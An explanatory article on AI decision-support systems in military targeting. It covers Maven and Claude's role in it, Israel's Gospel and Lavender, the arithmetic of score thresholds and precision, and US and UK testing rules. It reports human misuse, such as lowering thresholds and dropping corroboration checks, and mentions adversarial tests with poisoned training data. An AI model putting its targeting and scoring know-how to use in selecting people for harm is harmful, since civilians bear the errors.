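# AI targeting recommendations in military and security decisions: how they are accepted, restricted and refused

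## How an AI system produces a targeting recommendation

An AI decision support system for targeting is software that analyses surveillance and intelligence data and offers findings or proposals to a person, who decides what to do. Its output, a *recommendation*, may propose a building or a person as a target, an order of priority, a weapon for a strike or, in police and border work, somebody to watch or detain. Armed forces have used computer aids for such decisions for decades. The older ones mostly follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Developers of AI systems instead fit a statistical model to large amounts of data. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from a photograph to the label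 "missile launcher", and the rule is often hard to reconstruct afterwards.

The United States started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Israel's military called its May 2021 campaign in Gaza "the first AI war", referring to decision-support software rather than weapons. Ukrainian gunners use several programs that pass enemy positions to artillery, though Nadibaidze and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell whether some of them contain AI. NATO bought a version of the US Maven Smart System in March 2025. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used that system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

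### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the process by which military staffs turn a commander's aims into strikes and assess the results. The American manual for it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the staff is considering for possible action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create a particular effect. The United States has entered a reservation against that breadth. The American definition matters for AI because a camera records what a building looks like, but somebody has to infer what it does for the enemy.

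The manual divides the cycle into six phases. The right-hand column of the table gives the uses of AI that Nadibaidze and colleagues, CSIS and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describe, sorted by phase. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.)

| Phase | What people do | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | The commander sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and who may approve them | Simulations of how the adversary might respond |
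| 2. Target development and prioritization | Intelligence staff study possible targets, build a file on each and rank them | Detection in imagery, fusion of sources, ranking of people or places, summaries of documents |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weaponeers compare the available means of attack | Matching of munitions to targets, estimates of civilian damage |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander decides; subordinate commands assign forces | Ranked lists of aircraft or other assets, by time, distance and fuel |
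| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan the strike in detail and carry it out | Live positions, revised options when something moves |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts judge what the strike achieved | Assessment of damage from new imagery |

The phases overlap, and the time available for them varies widely. *Deliberate* targeting deals with targets that the staff already knows and can schedule. *Dynamic* targeting is for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, and leaves far less time for checks. Most of the work is in phase 2. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate from Merel Ekelhof's research on targeting that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work. AI can therefore affect most of the work that goes into a strike without controlling a weapon.

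### What comes out of the software

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the outputs into description, prediction and prescription. A description organises what sensors have recorded, such as eleven trucks in a yard. A prediction estimates something no sensor has recorded, such as where a unit will move next or whether the owner of a phone works for an armed group. A prescription proposes an action, such as striking a particular target first with a particular aircraft.

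Descriptions, predictions and prescriptions need different checks. An analyst can compare a description with the image it is based on, but there is usually no image to compare with a prediction about a person. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, scored people in Pakistan on their phone and travel records to find couriers for terrorist groups. A high score meant only that a person's records statistically resembled those of known couriers. Lavender, the Israeli database of suspected militants in Gaza, also makes predictions about people. To judge a prescription, a commander has to know what the developers set the software to optimise, since the fastest strike and the one that endangers the fewest people nearby may require different aircraft. Many systems mix all three kinds of output on one screen.

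### One building, from pixels to the approved list

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a long metal-roofed building beside a paved yard at the edge of a town. The joint force commander has already told the staff that the enemy's missile supply is the top priority, so the intelligence directorate has focused its collection on the district.

The image reaches the ground as a grid of brightness values. A computer-vision model trained on hand-labelled images processes the grid and returns rectangles, each with a label and a score: "storage building, 0.74", "heavy truck, 0.91", "missile transporter, 0.62". A score of 0.62 can be read as a 62 percent chance of being right only if somebody has checked the model's scores against known cases. Each rectangle whose score passes the operators' threshold appears on screen, and an imagery analyst accepts, corrects or deletes it. Here the analyst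 accepts the building and the trucks, and changes "missile transporter" to "long trailer, type unknown".

The software then attaches other records to the same coordinates, a step called fusion. It finds a six-year-old database entry that lists the site as an army depot, two intercepted calls from phones nearby, and drone video of deliveries at night. The building rises from 212th to ninth in the ranking of possible missile stores. An all-source analyst, whose job is to combine different kinds of intelligence, has to work out how much of that rise reflects new evidence. If the army flew the drone there only because of the old database entry, and someone judged the trucks to be military because of that same entry, the records are not independent, and several of them provide little more evidence than one. The entry's age is also a concern. An outdated classification was behind the US strike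 on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to preliminary findings described by Defense One.

A target developer now opens an electronic folder and records how the enemy uses the building and which part of it a strike would have to destroy. A language model can draft this text from the underlying reports. The developer has to compare the draft with those reports line by line, because a fluent summary can omit a "possibly" that appeared in a phone transcript.

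The developer's command nominates the building, which then goes through vetting, validation, listing and prioritization, in the order given in the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*. In vetting, other intelligence analysts check whether the evidence is sound. In validation, the staff checks whether an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law, and whether the building is on the no-strike list, the register of protected places and entities. Germany notes in a reservation to an older edition of NATO's doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that NATO may list an entity for policy reasons, so not every attack on a listed entity breaks the law. For software that uses the list as a filter, it is more dangerous to assume that any unlisted place may be attacked, because a clinic is protected even if nobody has recorded it.

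A weaponeer, the specialist who matches munitions to targets, checks the software's proposed bomb and its estimate of civilian harm. The proposal can change quickly. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines a case in which a target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already in the area, and the only bomb available has a larger blast radius. The software can recalculate the damage, but the officers still have to weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to people nearby.

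Then a military lawyer advises the commander. Three rules of international humanitarian law govern the advice:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage.
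- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

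In a May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas finds that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions whatever technology they use, and sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process AI may be used.

Finally, the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the prioritized list with the building on it. People made every decision, but they considered this building because the software ranked it highly, while several hundred others sat at the bottom of a list nobody had time to finish. This is Rosen and Anderson-Samways's main objection to the idea that decision support leaves human judgment intact, because the software has already shaped the set of choices before the officer sees it. A defender of these systems would reply that staffs have always had to leave most sites unexamined, and used to do so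 with less information. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how good the ranking is.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven began as a set of models that found objects in drone video. Lawfare recounts that early users saw the detections in their existing video viewers until 2018, when Colonel Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, began working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a dedicated display. Palantir's prototype won. "Maven" can therefore refer to the detection models, which the military calls automatic target recognition, or to the Maven Smart System, the platform that shows their output alongside other information. Press reports often conflate the two.

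The platform puts many feeds on one map. CSIS reported that CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told the institute that the number has since grown. On the map, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected object and opens a software-ranked list of aircraft or other assets. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on a live feed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

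Use of Maven has spread well beyond targeting cells. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among the newer uses. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October 2026, after some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This result concerns labour and speed, but CSIS also concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It offers no measurement of rigor or judgment. CSIS relied in part on unpublished Palantir documents, so its account is unusually detailed about features but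 has less information about errors. The Pentagon has not published the detection models' error rates in combat, the thresholds that operators set, the weights behind the rankings, or how often analysts reject a detection.

### What language models added

Maven had detection models and data fusion before it had language models. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced that they would bring Claude onto classified networks. Inside Maven, language models run through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Citing Palantir's documentation, CSIS lists Maven Threads, which lets a user analyse uploaded documents; Maven Agent Studio, which gives assistants access to an organisation's own information; and Maven Logic, which lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another tool helps staff decide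 which intelligence they may share with allies. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Claude's role in targeting became a matter of public dispute with the Iran war in 2026. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, and that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model. By its account, Claude helped coordinate other modules and served as a convenient interface, but did not recommend targets itself. Lyngaas, citing several people familiar with the operations, reports that tools like Claude sifted the data to flag potential targets for commanders.

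The two accounts can be reconciled. If an officer asks which missile sites have been active in the past two days, and Claude returns twelve out of several thousand detections, Defense One's description of the architecture still holds, because Claude has not detected anything in the images itself. But for the officer's purposes, its choice of twelve is a recommendation. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, described roughly this ability to Manson, saying that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. How often CENTCOM's staff used Claude in this way is not public.

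Claude lost its place in Maven in a contract dispute over limits on its use. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) states in passing that OpenAI has since taken Anthropic's place in Maven, though this is one newspaper's remark and deserves some caution. If it is correct, staffs can infer only a little about the new model's mistakes from whatever they had learned about Claude's.

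### The Gospel

Israel's Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) has a narrower function. Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, developed it, and its main user is a target division that the military founded in 2019 because the air force had run out of targets in earlier fighting in Gaza. According to officers and journalists, the software searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that resemble known enemy ones, and sends a proposal to an analyst, who forwards or drops it. The proposals have ranged from rocket launchers and command posts to the private homes of suspected militants. Once officers have accepted a target, they use another program, Fire Factory, to plan the strike. Bloomberg reported before the 2023 war that Fire Factory calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a timetable.

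Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that its targeting division went from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them. The division had hundreds of soldiers and used AI among other tools, so these figures probably don't measure the software's output alone, though many accounts treat them that way. At Kohavi's rate, the military would have attacked around 550 of the division's targets in the eleven days of fighting, while NPR reported that the software, called the Gospel, contributed about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck.

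The best public evidence on how the Gospel might go wrong comes from a friendly source, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank. Its review of the 2021 campaign found that the system had data on what counted as a target but not on what didn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Training a model on such data gives it few examples of buildings that looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless, which are the examples it needs most. The institute hoped that the military had since fixed this. The Israeli military says that its systems only help analysts, who must examine every target independently. It has not published the Gospel's inputs, the type of model, its error rate, or the share of strikes since October 2023 that began with a Gospel proposal.

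### Where decision support ends

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares these weapons with decision support systems. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support systems can be used in every phase. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas one by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

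The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some experts class a landmine as an autonomous weapon even though it contains no AI, because once a soldier has laid it, nobody chooses who sets it off. Some air-defence batteries can work either way. Their software tracks an incoming missile and either waits for the crew's consent to fire or, when seconds count, fires without it. When the crew must consent, the software is decision support attached to a weapon. In automatic mode, the battery is an autonomous weapon system, although it uses the same radar and much the same code. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a person who habitually follows the software can become a "passive approver", in which case the system is still called decision support but works more like an autonomous weapon.

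In US policy, the label given to an AI system affects which rules apply to it. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, in force in its 2023 version, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or proposes targets. Lyngaas reports that when CNN asked about the latest legal guidance for AI in war, a Pentagon official nonetheless pointed to this directive and added that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

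### Admission, narrowing and refusal

Several people can let a model's output through, limit it or stop it before it leads to a strike. *Admission* is the decision that a system, or one of its outputs, may serve as a basis for action. *Narrowing* restricts use to certain tasks, target types, places, data or levels of command. *Refusal* is a decision by a person, an institution or a model not to produce, supply or act on an output. In the invented case, the imagery analyst who struck out "missile transporter" refused one output. The command would have narrowed the system's use if it had ruled beforehand that vehicle detections could only prompt a second photograph, not support a nomination.

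| Who | Admission | Narrowing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or supplier | Releases a model for military use | Writes limits into the contract or trains them into the model | Declines to sell, to renew or to accept the customer's terms |
| Test authority | Confirms that the system met its requirements | Confirms this only for the sensors, terrain and targets in the test | Withholds approval |
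| Lawyer | Advises that the system or the strike is lawful | Advises conditions, such as a second source for every building | Advises against |
| Commander | Allows the system in the command; approves the target | Sets thresholds, target types and who may approve | Stops using the system; strikes the target off the list |
| Analyst | Accepts a label; nominates a target | Passes the output on for further collection only | Deletes the label; declines to nominate |

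Some of the powers in the table are stronger than others. Google let its Maven contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. An analyst's refusal removes only one box from one screen, unless someone records it and sends it back to the developers. Under the American manual, the lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision, so a legal objection takes effect only if the commander accepts it or a higher authority has required legal approval.

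## Score thresholds and false matches

Whoever sets a score threshold decides how many people or buildings the software shows analysts. The model only produces scores, for example a number between 0 and 1 for each person in a database. An officer or engineer picks a cut-off, say 0.8, and the software flags everyone at or above it. People who scored 0.81 and 0.99 then appear on the same list, and unless the display includes the scores, later reviewers can't tell who scored higher.

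Four quantities describe such a list:

- **True positive rate:** of the people who really are fighters, the share that the software flags.
- **False positive rate:** of the people who are not fighters, the share that it flags anyway.
- **Prevalence:** the share of fighters in the whole population that the software searches.
- **Precision:** of the people on the list, the share who are fighters.

An officer with the list in hand needs to know its precision, which follows from the other three:

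precision = (true positive rate × prevalence) ÷ (true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In an invented city of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters, a prevalence of 1 percent. The table compares two thresholds for the same model.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fighters flagged | 900 | 600 |
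| Fighters missed | 100 | 400 |
| Others flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 55% |

At the looser setting, about 85 percent of the people on the list are not fighters. The software finds nine in ten fighters and wrongly flags only one in twenty other people, which sounds good in a sales pitch. But the city has 1,000 fighters and 99,000 other people, so the list contains 900 fighters and 4,950 others. A figure for overall "accuracy" can hide this, because software that flagged nobody would classify 99 percent of the city correctly.

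Precision also varies by place, because the share of people who are fighters varies. Where half the people are fighters, the looser setting would reach about 95 percent precision with the same two rates. A test in a captured barracks is therefore a poor guide to how the software will do in a town.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold from the stricter setting to the looser one adds 4,755 people to the list, of whom 300, or about 6 percent, are fighters. That share is well below the 15 percent for the whole looser list because the added people have weaker scores. Officers who know only the overall precision will overestimate how likely the added people are to be fighters.

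A threshold implies a judgment about how the harms on each side compare. Let M be the harm of leaving a fighter alone, W the harm of acting against somebody who is not a fighter, and p the chance that a flagged person is a fighter. Acting does less harm than holding back only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, so p must exceed W ÷ (W + M). If the two harms are equal, p has to be above 50 percent. If acting against the wrong person is ten times worse, p has to be above 91 percent. For the extra 4,755 people, acting does less harm only if a missed fighter counts as about fifteen times worse than a strike on the wrong person.

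This is not a legal test. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites that presumption in arguing against scoring whole populations for suspicion. The algebra does show that no threshold is right for every use. If a flag only sends an analyst to read a file, W is an hour of work, and the looser threshold may be sensible. In passenger screening, W may be a missed flight or a night in a cell.

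### When a score is a probability

A score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 70 percent of the people scored at 0.7 turn out to be fighters, and likewise at every other score. To check this, testers sort known cases into bands by score and count the fighters in each band. A model can rank people well and still fail this check. For example, halving every score of a calibrated model would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities wrong.

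A model can also lose its calibration when the population changes. Suppose developers check a model on a file in which half the people are fighters, and a person who scores 0.9 there has a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, or odds of 9 to 1. In the invented city, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8 percent. The screen still shows 0.9 unless somebody has corrected for the difference.

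Developers often have no set of settled cases against which to check a model that identifies suspected militants. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 explained a tool for finding militants. The organisation believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which developers give the model a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown, including both civilians and undiscovered militants. The model can directly estimate the chance that somebody is on the list of known militants, which is lower than the chance that he is a militant. If the list held a random fifth of all militants, the developers would have to multiply each estimate by five to correct it, but they would need to know how many militants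 there are to work out that fraction.

The known cases are rarely a random sample. *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, cites a senior officer who said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war. The military then wanted the software to find those same people. Human Rights Watch concludes that the method relies heavily on guesswork. That seems too harsh on the technique, which can be useful when someone later checks the flagged cases, but it is a fair worry in a war where few people check them.

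Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would mean a 90 percent chance that the person belongs to whatever category the developers labelled, not a 90 percent chance that a strike is lawful. One of +972's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. The category of people who may lawfully be attacked as members of a group is narrower, and the Israeli military's own example of such a group is Hamas's military wing.

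The strike also has to reach the right person. If there is a 90 percent chance that a phone's registered owner is a fighter, and an independent 80 percent chance that he is carrying it, the chance that he is a fighter and has the phone with him is 72 percent. Human Rights Watch adds that neither cell-tower triangulation nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. No score can establish that an attack is proportionate, because attacking someone who is certainly a fighter may still be unlawful if he is asleep in a crowded apartment block.

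### Two sources with one origin

Armed forces try to catch false matches by asking for a second source. How much this helps depends on whether the second source can be right when the first is wrong. At the looser threshold, the system in the invented city flags 900 fighters and 4,950 others. A second system with the same two rates can then narrow the list to people both systems flag. The middle row of the table covers the case where the second system repeats 95 percent of the first one's correct flags and half of its false ones.

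| Relation of the second source to the first | Fighters flagged by both | Others flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | about 248 | 77% |
| Some shared data | 855 | 2,475 | 26% |
| Same origin, so the same results | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

An analyst who sees two systems agree cannot tell from the agreement alone which row applies. Suppose a man buys a second-hand phone that once belonged to a Hamas member. Call records link the phone to militants' numbers, its location history puts it at their meeting places, and a program that maps social contacts places its owner in their circle. All three findings come from the same phone. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged people who used a device that had once belonged to an operative.

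The Washington Post's reporting, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, suggests that officers would often have had trouble noticing this. An individual analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but senior commanders received reports that did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

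The Post's sources also said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. This rule was sensible because an informant's mistakes are likely to differ from those in a phone database. Two people said the military cut the requirement to one piece at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

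The same soldier described a facial recognition check in which troops obtained live photos of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's own database. A match is evidence of identity, and the check could reveal that a suspect had passed his phone to his brother. But a match is not further evidence that the suspect is a militant, because it only confirms that he is the man the database already lists as one. The soldier said that the matches seemed accurate, but that some of his colleagues worried that no one had confirmed the people were still active members.

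### What officers said about Lavender

The +972 investigation, published on 3 April 2024, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Developers train the model on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it scores other people by how closely their data resemble those members' data. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar "target machine" and mentions features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The Post, citing three people, describes a similar score and adds that being named in Hamas files could raise it.

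According to +972's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found its selections correct about 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its use on a large scale. The sources said the remaining human check could take 20 seconds for people Lavender marked as junior militants.

The 90 percent figure measures precision, since the staff drew the sample from people already flagged. With 300 names, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. The standard that the checkers applied is a bigger concern. +972 first describes the result as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, but later concludes that 10 percent of the human targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and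 employed its police. If the checkers counted police officers as correct matches, the share of wrongly flagged people was above 10 percent by the legal standard. The article also does not say what evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the records that had produced the scores, the check itself had the problem of shared origin.

The precision is also surprisingly high for a search of a whole population. The officers said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 percent of them, or 3,700, were marked wrongly, and Gaza had 40,000 militants, a round number in line with the Israeli military's "tens of thousands", then the software wrongly flagged about 0.16 percent of everybody else. That is a third of the false positive rate at the stricter threshold in the invented city. If the software considered only adult men, roughly a quarter of the population, the rate would be about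 0.7 percent. Israel collects an extraordinary amount of data in Gaza, so such rates are not impossible, but a lenient check would also explain them.

The figure of 3,700 mistaken names, which some later accounts give as a finding, is also doubtful because it multiplies the sample's error rate by the size of the list at its peak. Nobody has reported that the two belong to the same threshold. The senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that the number of names "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days when officers ran out of people with a high enough rating, they attacked people with lower ratings, under pressure from superiors who wanted more targets. When they used a broader definition, he said, the software began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. This fits the arithmetic of the invented city, and it means that the error rate among the added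 names was probably higher than 10 percent.

B. also defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A colleague argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the military has to accept a margin of error. This is a coherent position on how M compares with W, and human analysts make mistakes too. But it supports a fixed threshold, chosen for the errors the military is willing to accept. If the threshold falls whenever the list runs short, there is no stable error rate to accept.

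In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock draw a stronger conclusion. Rehak says that the military lowered the threshold until it had enough targets for the available aircraft, and that the targets therefore never had a material basis. If the military did lower the threshold this way, the supply of aircraft determined how much error it accepted, but there may still have been evidence against the people at the top of the ranking. Woodcock also cites 850,000 real-time detections in Gaza and Lebanon, a figure from the arms maker Elbit Systems. This figure is not a count of Lavender's output, and it may include the same vehicle many times.

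Woodcock and Rehak say they relied on investigative journalism, in particular the work of Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 article. Their 10 percent error rate therefore repeats his figure and does not confirm it. The Post did its own interviews, and its account of the scoring and the reduced checks is the best independent support for the +972 article, although some of the Post's unnamed sources may also have spoken to +972.

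### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, which also covered the testimonies, the IDF denied using any AI system to pick out militants or to estimate whether somebody is one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In a longer account that June, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) said its rules do not allow a person to be treated as a target solely because he is in the database. Under those rules, an analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides on the strike.

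Much of the IDF's reply is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the reply describes what the rules require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A ranked database is not a list of approved targets, but officers can use it as one by attacking everybody above a threshold with hardly any further checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on an international law blog, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

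The denial that any system predicts whether a person is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people take the final decisions. The denial could still be accurate about Lavender if the lecture was about a different system.

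In its longer account, the IDF also says its tools do not generate new intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach. If so, an entry in Lavender cannot count as a second source for the reports it came from.

Public information is not enough to settle the dispute. The IDF has not released the sample, the labels, the thresholds it used on any date, or the number of strikes that began with a Lavender score, so nobody can say how many of the 37,000 people the IDF attacked. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without full access to the systems.

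Even full access might not be enough. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a summary by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber of a later +972 investigation, says the military recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. TRT is hostile to Israel (the headline calls its army genocidal), and the claim needs better support. If it is true, an audit based on those records would find a precision of 100 percent at any threshold.

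## Testing a system before it is fielded

Before a system goes into use, testers can run it on cases whose answers they already know. Armed forces call this *test and evaluation*. It is meant to show what a system does under stated conditions, so that commanders can judge how closely those conditions resemble their own.

The American rules for the later stages are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It implements the department's general instruction on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The British counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026.

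JSP 936 separates compulsory requirements ("must") from good practice ("should"), but its cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. So a British system can apparently be in service without meeting every "must". Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal. Both sets of rules are national. The ministry calls a common approach across NATO vital. Without one, an ally that uses NATO's version of Maven has to trust another country's tests or repeat them.

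### From intended use to retesting

The table puts the American manual's requirements in the order in which a program would normally meet them.

| Step | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Test strategy with measures for each task; record of the model's uses and limits | Program manager; the Pentagon's operational test office reviews programs on its oversight list |
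| Data checks | Origin, quality and gaps of the data; proof that test cases were not used in training | Program manager, with a "trusted agent" for the test data |
| Component tests | Error rates of each model by itself | Developer and a joint test team |
| Whole-system tests | Errors of the models, displays and operators together | The service's operational test agency |
| Operational trials | Performance in realistic conditions, including under attack | The same agency, which writes the report |
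| Approval | Decision to proceed, with any limits | Milestone decision authority, the official in charge of acquisition decisions for the program |
| Monitoring | Changes in the incoming data; unexpected results | Program manager plans it; test agencies support it |
| Retesting | Fresh results for whatever changed | Program manager sets the triggers; test agency runs the tests |

If a program office wants a model that finds missile transporters in satellite images, the statement of intended use has to settle whether a detection may support a target nomination, which calls for a much lower error rate than a request for another image. Users can also find uses beyond those in the statement, and tests for the intended use don't cover them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven's operators, by experimenting, came to use a video-analysis tool for targeting.

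The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, adjust it with a second and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth so that the developers cannot tune the model to it. This set contains no images from the other three, and it should include unfamiliar scenes and faulty inputs. It may also contain synthetic images, which help when few photographs of an enemy vehicle exist, but a good result on those images depends partly on how the simulator generates them.

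This step is much harder for software like Lavender, because testers have few cases where they know the right answer. They can measure how often the software agrees with intelligence officers, which is useful but won't reveal mistakes that the software and the officers share.

In component tests, testers measure accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate). The program's own requirements set the figures the model must meet. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently, so the results apply only to the trained version that was tested.

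A good component can still fail inside the full system. Engineers may compress the model to run on smaller hardware, and the manual requires testers to consider how this affects its performance. Several models may also work in sequence. If five each get 99 percent of cases right and their errors are independent, all five are right in only about 95 percent of cases. Testers also examine whether operators can predict what the software will do, and whether they notice when it is working outside the conditions it was built for.

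In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests of targeting systems should cover this larger arrangement, including the command structure and the pace of operations. They write that AI companies mostly test models in static conditions, from which a military learns little about how an officer will perform with seconds to judge each of several thousand outputs. The manual's human-machine tests partly address this objection, provided that the testers reproduce the workload, because a trial that allows ten minutes per case is not a relevant test for an operator who will have twenty seconds in war.

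The test agency runs the operational trials under conditions like those of the intended mission. The manual also calls for tests against deliberate interference, such as poisoned training data or objects altered to fool the model. Under the manual, the agency then reports the results to the official who decides whether the program proceeds. That official can limit the approval to the conditions tested, for example to desert terrain and one type of satellite.

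After fielding, monitoring software can detect *data drift*, a change in the incoming data, without knowing the correct answers. If snow covers a region that was bare in the training images, the software can detect the change from the pixel values alone. An error rate is harder to monitor because someone has to find out what each flagged object really was. Under the manual, testers should support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version, and the program manager must decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test.

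### What an error-free test proves

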